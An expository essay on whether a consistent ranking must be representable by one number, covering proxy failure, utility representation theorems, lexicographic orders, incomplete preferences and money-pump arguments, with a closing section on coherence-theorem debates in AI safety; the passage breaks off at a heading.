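# Does consistent ranking require a single number? Fitness, utility and reward

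## What is claimed when a single number is called unavoidable?

Biologists rank types of organism by fitness, roughly the number of descendants each type leaves. Economists rank a person's options by utility, a number that is higher for options the person prefers. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, engineers rank behaviours by the reward each one earns. All three measures are scalars, which means each option gets a single real number rather than a list of numbers.

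Options usually differ in more than one way. A bird can be good at finding food and bad at escaping hawks, and a job can pay well and leave no free evenings. Theories of fitness, utility and reward still end in a single number, and one explanation is that consistency requires it. On this view, anything that ranks options consistently behaves as if it were maximising one number, however many measures feed into the ranking. The claim depends on what "ranks", "consistently" and "as if" mean, and a small example can clarify most of these terms.

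### A committee and three applicants

Suppose a university committee is ranking three applicants for one post. It wants the person who will be the best colleague over the next twenty years. Nobody can observe that today, so it scores each applicant from 0 to 10 on three things it can assess.

| Applicant | Research | Teaching | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Brandt | 5 | 8 | 7 |
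| Cole | 4 | 8 | 5 |

Each score is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that someone uses to select or reward in place of a goal they cannot observe directly.

Brandt equals Cole on teaching and beats Cole on research and references. One option Pareto dominates another when it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so we can rank Brandt above Cole without deciding which measure counts for more. Pareto dominance doesn't rank Adler against either of them, because Adler is ahead of both on research and behind both on teaching.

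To go further the committee needs a relation that covers the open pairs. The usual starting point, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), is "at least as good as". One applicant is better than another if the first is at least as good as the second and the second is not at least as good as the first. The two are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. Two properties of the relation then do most of the work:

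- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is at least as good as the other, or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

A comparison of options with both properties is a complete ranking. Ties are allowed.

Comparisons can have one of these properties without the other. If a committee uses only Pareto dominance, its comparisons are transitive but not complete, because it cannot rank Adler against Brandt. A committee can also compare every pair and still lack transitivity. Suppose the members are thinking about research when they compare Adler with Brandt, and they prefer Adler. They prefer Brandt to Cole because Brandt is equal on teaching and better on the other two measures. Just before they compare Cole with Adler, someone complains about lecturing, so they focus on teaching and prefer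 Cole. They now rank Adler above Brandt, Brandt above Cole and Cole above Adler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has an example with the same structure, in which a buyer compares one pair of cars on speed, the next on safety and the last on beauty.

What about a committee that looks hard at Adler and Brandt and still has no verdict? It may think them equally good. It may also think them incomparable, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good. A small change helps to tell these apart. Let a late letter lift Adler's references from 6 to 7. If the two had been equally good before, the improved Adler should now be better than Brandt, and a committee that still cannot say so did not regard them as equal in the first place. The philosopher Joseph Raz made the point with a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, which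 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses. (Usage varies here. That entry calls the relation "incommensurable" and keeps "incomparable" for a narrower case.)

A scalar representation of a ranking is a function u that gives each option a number, with u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A is at least as good as B. The simplest way for the committee to produce such numbers is a weighted sum, which multiplies each measure by a fixed weight and adds the results. With equal weights, the totals are Adler 19, Brandt 20 and Cole 17. If research counts double, they are 28, 25 and 21, and Adler moves to the top. If teaching counts double, they are 23, 28 and 25, and Adler drops to the bottom. Brandt stays above Cole in all three cases, as Pareto dominance requires, but Adler's place depends on the weights, which the table of scores does not determine.

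Neither of the defective committees has a scalar representation. Any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so they cannot represent the committee with an incomparable pair. The committee with the circular ranking would have to give Adler a higher number than Brandt, Brandt a higher number than Cole, and Cole a higher number than Adler, which would make Adler's number higher than itself.

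Whether the numbers exist is a separate question from how much they mean. Ordinal numbers represent only order. If the committee's totals are ordinal, then 19, 20 and 17 are equivalent to 2, 3 and 1, or to 5, 900 and 1. Cardinal numbers also represent the relative size of differences, so if the totals are cardinal, it is meaningful to say that Brandt leads Adler by less than Adler leads Cole. The entry on decision theory gives the example of a person choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This person might find Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff or hardly better than Amsterdam, and the ordinal numbers would be the same in both cases.

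Arithmetic on ordinal numbers can therefore mislead. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one pair of options is numbered 2 and 4, which average 3, and another pair is numbered 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps all four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second pair now has the higher average.

### The argument from the need to choose

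In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2024), John, Caldwell and colleagues state the view that consistent choice implies a single number. Their main subject is what they call proxy failure, the tendency of a proxy to become a worse guide to a goal once someone rewards it or selects on it. Economists know this tendency as Goodhart's law.

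The opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials who feared plague paid residents for dead rats, and later for just the tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails. People soon saw live rats without tails in the city, perhaps spared so that they could breed, and some residents began to farm rats. When the programme ended, the farmed rats went free and the rat population surged.

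The article describes all such cases with four terms. The regulator is the part of a system that seeks to bring about some state, the goal, by giving feedback to the agents. The proxy is the output or property of each agent that the regulator uses to approximate the goal. In Hanoi, the colonial government was the regulator, fewer rats was the goal, the residents were the agents, and corpses or tails were the proxy. In the hiring case, the committee is the regulator and the applicants are the agents. None of the terms implies a mind, and John and colleagues also count peahens as regulators of peacocks, with the tail as the proxy for the quality of offspring. They also treat patterns of activity in the brain as agents that compete for reinforcement.

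Why use a proxy at all? They give three reasons. Regulators often cannot observe the goal, and they cannot foresee everything that an agent's behaviour will lead to. They also have to choose, and it is from this need that the argument for a single number starts. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. A regulator has to identify the better of any two options.
2. It has to do so consistently.
3. The options therefore stand in a rank order.
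4. A single scalar can describe that order.
5. A system with many proxies therefore amounts to a system with one final proxy.

*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a varied and changing set of proxies as the remedy. *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (Braganza, John and colleagues, 2024), a reply to this and other commentaries on the original article, argues that, so far as a system's decisions are consistent, even the pursuit of many proxies "can be redescribed as a function producing one final scalar". Its example is the journal impact factor, a single figure compiled from many inputs, which researchers and journals can still game. On this view, adding inputs does not remove the risk of proxy failure.

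The words "any two" in the opening step assume completeness, which is more than some choosers need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences points out that a person who faces five objects and knows that the first is the best can take it without ranking the other four. The size of the assumption also depends on what a ranking records. If it records choices, and the regulator always has to choose something, completeness is guaranteed, but if it records judgements about which option is better, the regulator may pick one of two options without having judged which is better. For this part of the argument, John and colleagues cite the revealed preference approach in economics, which infers preferences from choices.

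"Consistently" means at least transitivity. The paper explains it as coherent and not self-contradictory, with the example that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. That example covers only strict betterness, but a scalar representation needs ties to be transitive too. Suppose a drinker who dislikes sweet coffee is given 1,000 cups, where the first has no sugar and each later cup has one grain more than the cup before. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and calls them equally good, but clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Giving equal numbers to each pair of neighbours would give the first and last cups the same number, which contradicts that preference. The drinker's judgments can satisfy transitivity of "better than", but they violate transitivity of "at least as good as".

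The argument has to get from a rank order to a scalar. The reply supports this step by observing that scalar values "map to unambiguous orderings". That is true, since any assignment of numbers to options puts the options in order, but it is the reverse of what the argument needs. A family of theorems gives the conditions under which an order can be represented by numbers. For a finite list of options, completeness and transitivity are enough.

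Saying that a single number "can describe" a ranking is a weaker claim than saying that the ranker "uses" one. A committee might talk through the files, vote, and end up with exactly the order that equal weights would have given, although no member added anything up. Showing that its choices match those of a maximiser of one number redescribes those choices, whatever goes on inside the committee. The article moves between the two claims rather quickly. It defines a proxy as something the regulator uses, but concludes that "a single scalar proxy is implied" because a scalar can describe the options. The reply's wording, "can be redescribed", is more careful.

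John and colleagues acknowledge that not all goals can be ordered, citing Kenneth Arrow's work on combining the preferences of many people. They conclude that a single proxy follows only to the degree that consistent decisions are desirable. They also allow the number to be either explicit, like an impact factor or the objective function of an AI system, or implicit, in which case researchers may have to infer it from observed choices.

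The reply also concedes that its argument does not apply to Kurth-Nelson's group or to another commentator, Sacco, because they drop the requirement that a system's decisions be consistent. If people have one system that regulates fluids and another that regulates carbohydrates, and the two rank the same products differently with no common measure, then no single utility function covers all the products. The reply also accepts that using several proxies can make failure less likely or slower, even where one combined number would describe the result.

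The scalar claim is partly a decision about scope. Two of the commentaries suggested extending proxy failure to proxies that are not numbers, such as a doctor's short list of questions for spotting a heart attack, or the literal wording of an instruction. The authors declined because they wanted to keep the link with the mathematics of optimisation and thought that a proxy's scalar form was central to how feedback amplifies it.

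The article applies the argument to fitness, utility and reward together, as the scalars behind natural selection, most of economics and reinforcement learning. But the three numbers have different roles. Fitness is essentially a count of descendants. Utility, which economists once understood as an amount of pleasure, now usually summarises a person's preferences or choices. Reward is a training signal that shapes behaviour during learning, and an engineer typically specifies it beforehand. The article lists fitness and utility among the scalar metrics that decision systems rely on, but its table of examples also presents them as the goal, with dopamine in the brain as the proxy.

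## When can a consistent ranking be written as one number?

John and colleagues move from a rank order to a single number that describes it. That step works for any finite list of options, such as three applicants, and for many infinite collections, but completeness and transitivity do not guarantee it for all of them.

### Options that fit in a list

If a finite set of options has a complete ranking, each option x can be assigned a number u(x), the number of options that x is at least as good as, counting x itself. When the hiring committee weights its three measures equally, Brandt gets 3, Adler 2 and Cole 1.

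To see why these counts always match the ranking, compare any two options x and y:

- Suppose x is at least as good as y. By transitivity, x is also at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. Every option in y's count is therefore in x's count, so u(x) ≥ u(y).
- Suppose x is not at least as good as y. By completeness, y is then better than x. Every option in x's count is in y's count, for the same reason as before, and y's count also includes y itself, which x's count lacks. So u(y) > u(x).

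If a ranking lacks transitivity or completeness, the counts don't match it. The committee with the circular ranking would give all three applicants a count of 2, which makes them equal even though the committee considers no two of them equal. If the committee uses only Pareto dominance, Brandt gets 2 and the others get 1, which puts Brandt above Adler even though the committee has made no such judgement.

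Counting also fails when there are infinitely many options. If the options are fractions and larger ones are better, every fraction is at least as good as infinitely many others. Counting with shrinking weights solves this for any countable set, meaning a set whose members can be put in a list that eventually reaches each one. The fractions are countable, although their list can't be in order of size.

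Call the listed options x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. For each xₙ that x is at least as good as, add 2⁻ⁿ to x's total:

u(x) = the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every n for which x is at least as good as xₙ

The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so every total is finite. The two-part proof then carries over. If y is better than x, and y is the k-th option on the list, y's total includes everything in x's total and at least 2⁻ᵏ more.

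In effect, u(x) measures the size of the set of options that x matches or beats. *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist* starts from a similar measure on countable sets and extends it to larger ones. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, instead assigns the numbers one option at a time. A new option gets a higher number than all the earlier options if it is better than all of them, a lower number if it is worse than all of them, and a fraction between two earlier options' numbers if it falls between those options. Such a fraction always exists, so every new option can be given a number.

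### The general condition

The real numbers are not countable. Given any list of them, one can build a number that differs from the first entry in the first decimal place, from the second entry in the second place, and so on, so it is not on the list. Theories that treat money, time or quantities of goods as real numbers therefore allow more options than any list can contain.

Some rankings of uncountable sets still have a scalar representation. This requires a countable set of options that is order-dense, meaning that whenever x is better than y, the set contains some option d such that x is at least as good as d and d is at least as good as y. The option d can be x or y itself. If the options are amounts of money and more is better, the rational amounts form such a set, because a rational number lies between any two different real numbers.

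A complete ranking can be represented by assigning one number to each option exactly when it has a countable order-dense subset. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, calls this theorem the most important result in utility theory. He traces it to Georg Cantor in 1895 and credits Garrett Birkhoff (1948) and Gerard Debreu (1954) with stating it explicitly.

The benchmarks are enough to construct the numbers. Following Mandler, we list the benchmarks and score each option against each one: 2 if the option is better, 1 if the two are equally good and 0 if it is worse. We then multiply the score against the n-th benchmark by 2⁻ⁿ and add up the results. If x is better than y, x never scores lower than y against any benchmark. Some benchmark also lies between x and y or ties with one of them, and x scores higher than y against it, so x has the higher total.

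Fishburn proves the converse by using the numbers to construct the set of benchmarks. There are only countably many intervals with fractions as endpoints, and from each one that contains some option's number, he picks one such option. These picks separate any two options that have a third strictly between them. Each remaining pair has nothing between it and leaves a gap on the number line. These gaps don't overlap and each contains a fraction, so there are only countably many. Adding the options at their ends completes the set.

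Order-density seems to be a structural assumption rather than part of being consistent. Fishburn separates axioms that express the coherence of a person's preferences from those that are "structural and/or simplifying assumptions", and he concedes that order-density has no simple, intuitive interpretation. Someone can compare every pair of options, never violate transitivity, and still have a ranking without countable benchmarks. Textbooks have sometimes missed this. In *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* (1989), Varma criticises a finance text by Fama and Miller for asserting that comparability and transitivity are sufficient for a utility function to exist when the options are lists of real numbers.

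### A consistent ranking with no scalar

The standard counterexample is a lexicographic rule, which compares options on the first measure and uses the next one only to break ties, the way a dictionary orders words. Suppose the hiring committee puts research first and looks at teaching only when two applicants are exactly equal on research. Let the research score be any real number and the teaching score be either 1 or 2, since the proof in Dean's lecture notes, *Utility Maximization 2*, needs only two values for the second measure.

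Suppose a scalar representation u existed. For every research score a, the applicant (a, 2) is better than (a, 1), so u(a, 2) is larger than u(a, 1), and there is an interval of numbers between them. If b is a higher research score than a, then even (b, 1) is better than (a, 2), so the whole interval for b lies above the interval for a. Every interval contains a fraction, and because the intervals don't overlap, each real-valued research score would have a different fraction. But the fractions are countable and the real numbers are not, so u cannot exist.

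The same problem can arise with only one measure. Fishburn ranks the numbers from −1 to 1 by their distance from zero and breaks ties by placing the positive number above the negative one. Each pair, such as −0.3 and 0.3, would again need its own interval.

Mandler shows that a ranking with no ties anywhere on the plane can still be written as one number, so the standard textbook explanation, that the plane contains too many points to fit on a line, is wrong. Suppose research and teaching scores are both real numbers, and the committee lists yes-or-no questions such as "is research at least 6.5?" and "is teaching at least 4.2?", with one question for every measure and every fraction. To compare two applicants, it finds the first question that only one of them passes and prefers that applicant. Any two applicants with different scores differ on some question, so the ranking has no ties. Each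 applicant's number is the sum of 3⁻ⁿ over every question n that the applicant passes. All the questions after question n are together worth only half as much as question n, so they can never reverse the order set by question n.

Whether the original rule can be written as one number depends on the position of its uncountable measure. *The representability number of a chain* (Giarlotta, 2005) gives the exact condition for rules with finitely many measures. A lexicographic rule has a scalar representation if every measure except the last takes only countably many values and the last has a scalar representation of its own. For example, suppose a is a whole number and b is any non-negative real number. If a is compared first, a + b/(1 + b) represents the rule, because the second term rises with b but never reaches 1. If b is compared first, no single number can represent the rule, even if a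 can take only two values.

When both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, the rule is just a weighted sum:

u(a, b) = 101a + b

Suppose two measures, a and b, are scored in whole points from 0 to 100, and b matters only when a is tied. The number 101a + b gives the same ranking, because one extra point on a adds 101 and b can make up at most 100. With a third measure c on the same scale, the number becomes 10,201a + 101b + c. So a committee that says research has absolute priority over teaching can still have a finite exchange rate between the two, as long as the scores come in steps.

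### Systems with finite precision

Any instrument that reports a fixed number of digits over a fixed range has finitely many possible readings. A system that ranks options only by such readings distinguishes finitely many levels, so if its ranking is complete and transitive, the counting proof shows that it has a scalar representation. The counterexample also requires a chooser to establish that two real numbers are exactly equal before using the tie-breaker, which no measurement of finite precision can do. The step from a rank order to a scalar therefore looks safe for the regulators that John and colleagues have in mind, whether colonial officials or journals.

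The single number may take more bits to store than either of the measures it combines. If two scores take 32 bits each and the rule is lexicographic, a number that keeps every distinction takes 64 bits. Rounding it to 32 bits would give the same number to some options that the rule ranks differently.

Finite precision can also damage transitivity. If a chooser compares two options directly and treats them as equal whenever the difference is too small to notice, its judgements may not be transitive, as with the drinker who can't taste one extra grain of sugar. Rounding each weight to the nearest gram before comparing them avoids this problem. Fishburn reports a theorem that covers many such cases with finitely many options. Each option can be given a number so that one option is better than another exactly when its number is more than 1 higher. For example, if the drinker prefers less sugar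 but notices only differences of more than 50 grains, each cup's number can be its grains of sugar divided by −50. This describes the drinker's judgements with one number per cup and a threshold, but it is not a scalar representation, because cups with different numbers can count as equally good.

### Continuity

Models with real-valued options usually ensure that the ranking can be written as one number by assuming that it is continuous. Roughly, this means that a strict preference survives small enough changes to either option. Formally, if two sequences of options xₙ and yₙ approach x and y, and xₙ is at least as good as yₙ for every n, then x is at least as good as y.

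The lexicographic rule fails this test. The pairs (5.1, 0), (5.01, 0), (5.001, 0) and so on are all better than (5, 1), because their first numbers are higher. They approach (5, 0), which is worse than (5, 1).

Debreu proved that a continuous complete ranking of bundles of finitely many goods, in real-valued quantities, can be represented by a continuous scalar. Dean's short proof shows where the benchmarks come from. Suppose x is better than y but nothing on the straight line between them ranks strictly between them. The midpoint must then be at least as good as x or no better than y. In the first case we replace x with the midpoint, and in the second we replace y. Repeating this brings the two ends together at a single point z. By continuity, z is at least as good as x, and y is at least as good as z, which contradicts the assumption that x is better than y. So some bundle on the line ranks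 strictly between x and y, and by continuity we can adjust it slightly to make all its quantities rational numbers without changing that. The benchmarks are the bundles with rational quantities, which are countable.

That last step depends on the space of options being separable, which means that some countable set of options comes arbitrarily close to every option. The set of all endless streams of yearly income within fixed bounds is not separable if the distance between two streams is the largest gap between them in any year. There are uncountably many streams made up only of 0s and 1s, and any two of them are 1 apart, so no countable set can come close to them all.

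Arias de Reyna, Estevez Toranzo and Herves Beloso (1993) proved in *On Non Representable Preferences* that every non-separable metric space (a metric space is one with a measure of distance) has a complete ranking that is continuous but has no scalar representation. They take uncountably many points that are all at least some fixed distance apart and put a small ball around each. The quality of the options rises towards the centre of each ball, to a different height in each, on a scale called the long line. For any countable list of options, some option is then better than everything on the list. This can't happen in a ranking with a scalar representation, because some countable list would have numbers that reach or approach the upper limit, and no option could be better than everything on that list.

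### One number or a list of numbers

How else can a complete ranking fail to have a scalar? Beardon and co-authors answered this in *The non-existence of a utility function...* (2002). As Giarlotta restates the result, once tied options count as one, every failure contains at least one of three structures:

- An uncountable ascent in which each option has only countably many below it, as on the long line, or the same thing upside down.
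- A part of the lexicographic plane that has no scalar representation.
- An Aronszajn line, an uncountable order that contains no such ascent or descent, and in which every part that does have a scalar representation is countable.

The economist John Chipman drew a more radical conclusion from the lexicographic case. According to *Continuous Multi-utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* (2024), he held that utility is by nature a list of real numbers, compared in dictionary order, and that the list is preferable even when a single number exists. He also objected that countability has no intuitive appeal in economics. In *The Foundations of Utility* (1960), he proved that any complete ranking, whatever the options are, can be represented by such lists, and he gave an extra axiom under which one number is enough.

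Mandler develops the idea using yes-or-no criteria, the simplest possible entries. Any complete ranking can be reproduced by using one criterion for each option z, "is this at least as good as z?", and letting the first criterion that separates two options decide between them. This can require an enormous number of criteria, so Mandler defines the intrinsic length of a ranking as the number of yes-or-no criteria in the shortest sequence that produces it. A ranking with n levels needs log₂ n criteria, rounded up. For 1,000 levels that is 10, although there are 499,500 pairs of levels to compare. The 10 criteria can be found by numbering the levels from 0 to 999 in binary and asking about one digit at a time.

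Comparing two numbers written out in digits also follows a lexicographic rule, since the first digit at which they differ decides which is larger. Mandler shows that a ranking has a scalar representation exactly when one ordinary sequence of yes-or-no criteria, finite or infinite, can produce it. The lexicographic plane needs two infinite sequences, with all the digits of the first measure followed by all the digits of the second. A single real number cannot hold them in that order, because each of its digits has only finitely many digits before it.

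Chipman's position is therefore closer to the usual one than it sounds. When a scalar exists, it carries the same information as the list. Nobody could follow a longer list with no scalar equivalent as a procedure, because some comparisons would require working through infinitely many criteria first. If a chooser applies yes-or-no tests one at a time and always settles a comparison after finitely many, its ranking has a scalar representation, even if the list of tests never ends. Mandler objects that economists treat the existence of a scalar as a sign that a ranking is simple. The lexicographic ordering of the plane has no scalar representation, but two measures and a priority between them describe it completely.

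A single value can also represent a lexicographic ranking if it can include infinitesimals, which are positive quantities smaller than every positive fraction. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, represents the lexicographic plane by r + εs, where r is the first measure, s is the second and ε is an infinitesimal. No difference in s can then outweigh a difference in r. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, prove a related result for any complete system of preferences that meets a standard of coherence modelled on betting. These values aren't scalars in the usual sense, because they aren't real numbers.

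All of these results assume completeness. When some options are incomparable, a number can at most preserve the strict comparisons. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) shows that such a number can exist even without a countable order-dense subset.

### How much the number means

A scalar representation of a ranking is never unique. If u represents a ranking and f is any strictly increasing function, then f(u) also represents it, because larger inputs to f always give larger outputs and the order of the options stays the same. Conversely, if u and v both represent the ranking, then v is higher exactly where u is higher, so an increasing transformation turns one into the other.

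The numbers are therefore ordinal, meaning that only their order matters. In the countable construction, shuffling the list can change the totals but not the ranking. We also can't tell from the existence of a scalar how much one measure counts against another. If the committee puts research first and teaching second, each scored from 0 to 10, the formula 11a + b gives Adler 103, Brandt 63 and Cole 52. Counting gives them 3, 2 and 1, which is the same ranking. Economists need further assumptions, usually about lotteries, to interpret the sizes of the differences.

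The two sets of numbers are interchangeable for choosing the best applicant, but not for paying out rewards in proportion to the numbers. Adler would get about twice as much as Cole under the first set and three times as much under the second.

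## Must a consistent chooser be able to compare every pair of options?

The theorems that turn a ranking into one number all assume completeness, and so does the argument of John and colleagues. The small-improvement argument suggests that a person can fail this assumption without ever contradicting themselves.

### Two careers and a small raise

*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) uses the example of Patricia, who could become an artist or a banker. Suppose she has thought about both careers and prefers neither. Someone then offers her a slightly higher income as an artist. She would rather be an artist with the extra income than without it, but she still doesn't prefer the better-paid artist's career to banking.

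If Patricia had regarded the two careers as equally good, the raise would have settled the matter. It didn't, so, like the hiring committee after Adler's references improved, she neither prefers one option nor regards the two as equal.

A defender of completeness can answer that one career is better for Patricia and she doesn't know which. That may be true of how the careers would turn out. It is less convincing as a claim about her preferences, since she might be unable to rank the careers even if she knew exactly what each life would be like.

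Philosophers disagree about what the gap is. Joseph Raz holds that neither career is better, they aren't equal, and no further comparison holds between them. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that they are comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, but Mozart is clearly more creative than some very bad sculptor. Chang imagines the sculptor improving in tiny steps until he matches Michelangelo. She thinks no tiny step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Critics reply that her argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap.

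John Broome's *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) treats gaps in comparability as vagueness. In a series of careers as an artist, running from destitute to lavishly paid, a career in banking is better than those at the bottom and worse than those at the top. In the middle it is indeterminate which is better, much as it is indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Each way of making "better" precise gives a complete ranking.

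For Raz and Chang, then, no single number can represent how the two careers compare. On Broome's view, there are many complete rankings, each of which may have its own number, and nothing determines which ranking is correct.

### A set of functions in place of one

Economists usually model such gaps with a multi-utility representation, which replaces the single function with a set U of functions:

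x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U

If functions in the set rank two options differently, the options are incomparable. A set with only one function is an ordinary scalar representation.

Efe Ok developed this approach for incomplete preferences, and Özgür Evren and Ok (2011) showed that any transitive relation has such a set of functions, provided each option is at least as good as itself. For each option z, let one function give 1 to everything at least as good as z and 0 to everything else. If x is at least as good as y, transitivity guarantees that x gets a 1 from every function that gives y a 1. If x is not at least as good as y, the function for y gives y a 1 and x a 0.

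Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved a version for lotteries. One lottery is at least as good as another when its expected utility (the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities) is at least as high under every function in the set. The set shrinks as someone makes more comparisons, and complete preferences reduce it to one function. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) extends the approach to people whose beliefs about probabilities are also imprecise.

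Suppose Patricia scores careers on pay and meaning, and she is sure only that neither measure deserves more than twice the weight of the other. Two functions are enough to represent her view, one that gives pay twice the weight of meaning and one that gives meaning twice the weight of pay. Any weighting in between gives a weighted average of those two totals, up to scale, so if both functions rank one career above another, every weighting in between does too.

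| Career | Pay | Meaning | Pay + 2 × meaning | 2 × pay + meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist | 2 | 8 | 18 | 12 |
| Artist with raise | 3 | 8 | 19 | 14 |
| Banker | 9 | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| Accountant | 6 | 4 | 14 | 16 |

Both functions rank the artist with the raise above the artist without it. They also both rank the banker above the accountant, even though accountancy scores higher on meaning. Patricia can therefore rank some pairs that Pareto dominance does not. The functions disagree about the other four pairs.

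Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a single number for each option can still partly represent a chooser's preferences when some pairs can't be compared. His one-way utility gives x a higher number than y whenever x is better than y, but a higher number doesn't imply that an option is better. For a finite list, each option's number can be the count of options it matches or beats.

In Patricia's case, adding pay and meaning with equal weights gives 10, 11, 12 and 10, in the order of the table. These totals fit both of her preferences. They also rank banking above both versions of the artist's career, and tie the artist's career without the raise with accountancy, although she has made neither judgement. The totals in the column that doubles meaning also fit both preferences, but they rank both versions of the artist's career above banking.

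Someone who can't compare every pair of options can still pick the one with the highest one-way utility and never pass over a better one, because a better option would have a higher number. But these numbers can't describe that person's preferences, because when one option has a higher number than another, we can't tell whether the person prefers it or couldn't compare the two.

### Does having to choose fill the gaps?

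*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports a common defence of completeness, that "people, in the end, make choices". Patricia will end up in some career, but if she would pick art on one day and banking on another, we learn little about her preferences from a single choice.

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, noticed how hard it is to distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences. He worked with the relation "is not preferred to", which is complete almost by definition, because two options can't each be preferred to the other. But when there is a gap, this relation can fail to be transitive. Patricia doesn't prefer being an artist with the raise to being a banker, and she doesn't prefer being a banker to being an artist without the raise. If the relation were transitive, she wouldn't prefer being an artist with the raise to being one without it, but she does.

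Real choosers may violate completeness and transitivity at once. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds both violations together in experimental choices under uncertainty. Multi-utility models can't represent this combination, because a ranking that requires every utility function to agree is always transitive.

### Pumping money out of a cycle

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves the agent with something worse than it could have kept. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of a new university recruit in 1955 with a contract as a full professor at $5,000. The recruit prefers this post to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because in each case the extra prestige outweighs the small loss of pay. But the recruit also prefers the assistant professorship to the full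 professorship, because it pays much more.

The dean charges $20 for each swap. The recruit pays to go from full to assistant professor, then to associate, then back to full, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

A recruit who can see all three offers coming would escape. The last swap leads back to the full professorship minus the fees, which is worse than being an assistant professor, so the recruit should stop after the first swap. The dean can get around this by asking for money at the start:

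1. Pay $20 to keep the full professorship and hear no more offers.
2. If the recruit refuses, swap it for the associate professorship, free.
3. If the recruit refuses again, swap it for the assistant professorship, free.

The recruit would accept the assistant professorship if that offer came. The offer of the associate post is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and the recruit would take associate. The opening offer is then a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post, so the recruit pays the $20. By refusing every offer, the recruit would have kept the same contract without paying.

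### Pumping money out of a gap

Suppose Patricia already has the artist's career with the raise. Someone offers to swap it for a career in banking, and then to swap banking for the artist's career without the raise. She has no preference against either trade. If she makes both, she loses the raise and gets nothing in return.

This is weaker than the dean's scheme because nothing in her preferences makes her accept. She could stop at banking, in which case nobody has exploited her. Gustafsson agrees that it is an implausible way to exploit someone. He argues that Patricia should refuse the first trade as a precaution, since it might lead to something worse than what she has and can't lead to anything she prefers. He then constructs a scheme that takes advantage of this precaution. In a version with Patricia, she receives up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series:

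1. Pay $1 and keep the artist's career with the raise.
2. Pay $2 and keep it.
3. Swap it for banking, free.
4. Swap it for banking and pay $1.

Assume that a few dollars are too little to make her prefer either career to the other. At offer 4 she might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with banking minus $1, which is worse than banking, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to banking, so she accepts it as a precaution. This makes offer 2 a choice between art minus $2 and banking, and again she might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 1 could therefore cost her $2 and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to paying $1. She pays $1, although she could have refused all four offers and kept her career for free.

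The argument depends on the premise that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available to the chooser, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this premise, the options Patricia turned down earlier should not affect what she chooses now.

### Refusing anything worse than what one turned down

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, rejects that premise. He proposes that an agent should never choose an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. Under this rule, Patricia may swap the better-paid artist's career for banking, but she won't then swap banking for the worse-paid artist's career.

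The policy also protects Patricia from the four offers. If she has turned down banking at offer 3, she won't accept banking minus $1 at offer 4. Refusing the offers can then leave her only with her present career or banking, so she has no reason to pay.

The policy never requires her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which choices are coming. She would turn down an option only if some later option were no worse than it, and the policy always allows that later option. Everything the policy excludes is worse than the option she turned down. If she preferred an excluded option to the later one, then by transitivity the later one would also be worse than the option she turned down, which contradicts her reason for turning it down.

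In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proves more general results. His rule lets an agent choose any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan beat at an earlier stage. An agent that plans ahead with this rule never suffers an avoidable sure loss, even if its preferences are incomplete. With suitable foresight, this also holds when chance events affect the outcomes.

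The policy only affects choices that Patricia's preferences leave open, so following it never requires her to choose an option she considers worse. Gustafsson would object that a career she can no longer have shouldn't affect what she does now. His argument gives her a reason to rank the options she can't now compare only if she also accepts that past options must not decide such choices.

This has become a dispute about what AI researchers call coherence theorems. *Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and Lorell, describes these as theorems that are supposed to show that a system either maximises some utility function or wastes resources. Thornley says that no such theorems exist. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes completeness and isn't about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are about exploitation, but they rest on premises that one can reject, such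 as separability.

### Does such an agent become complete anyway?

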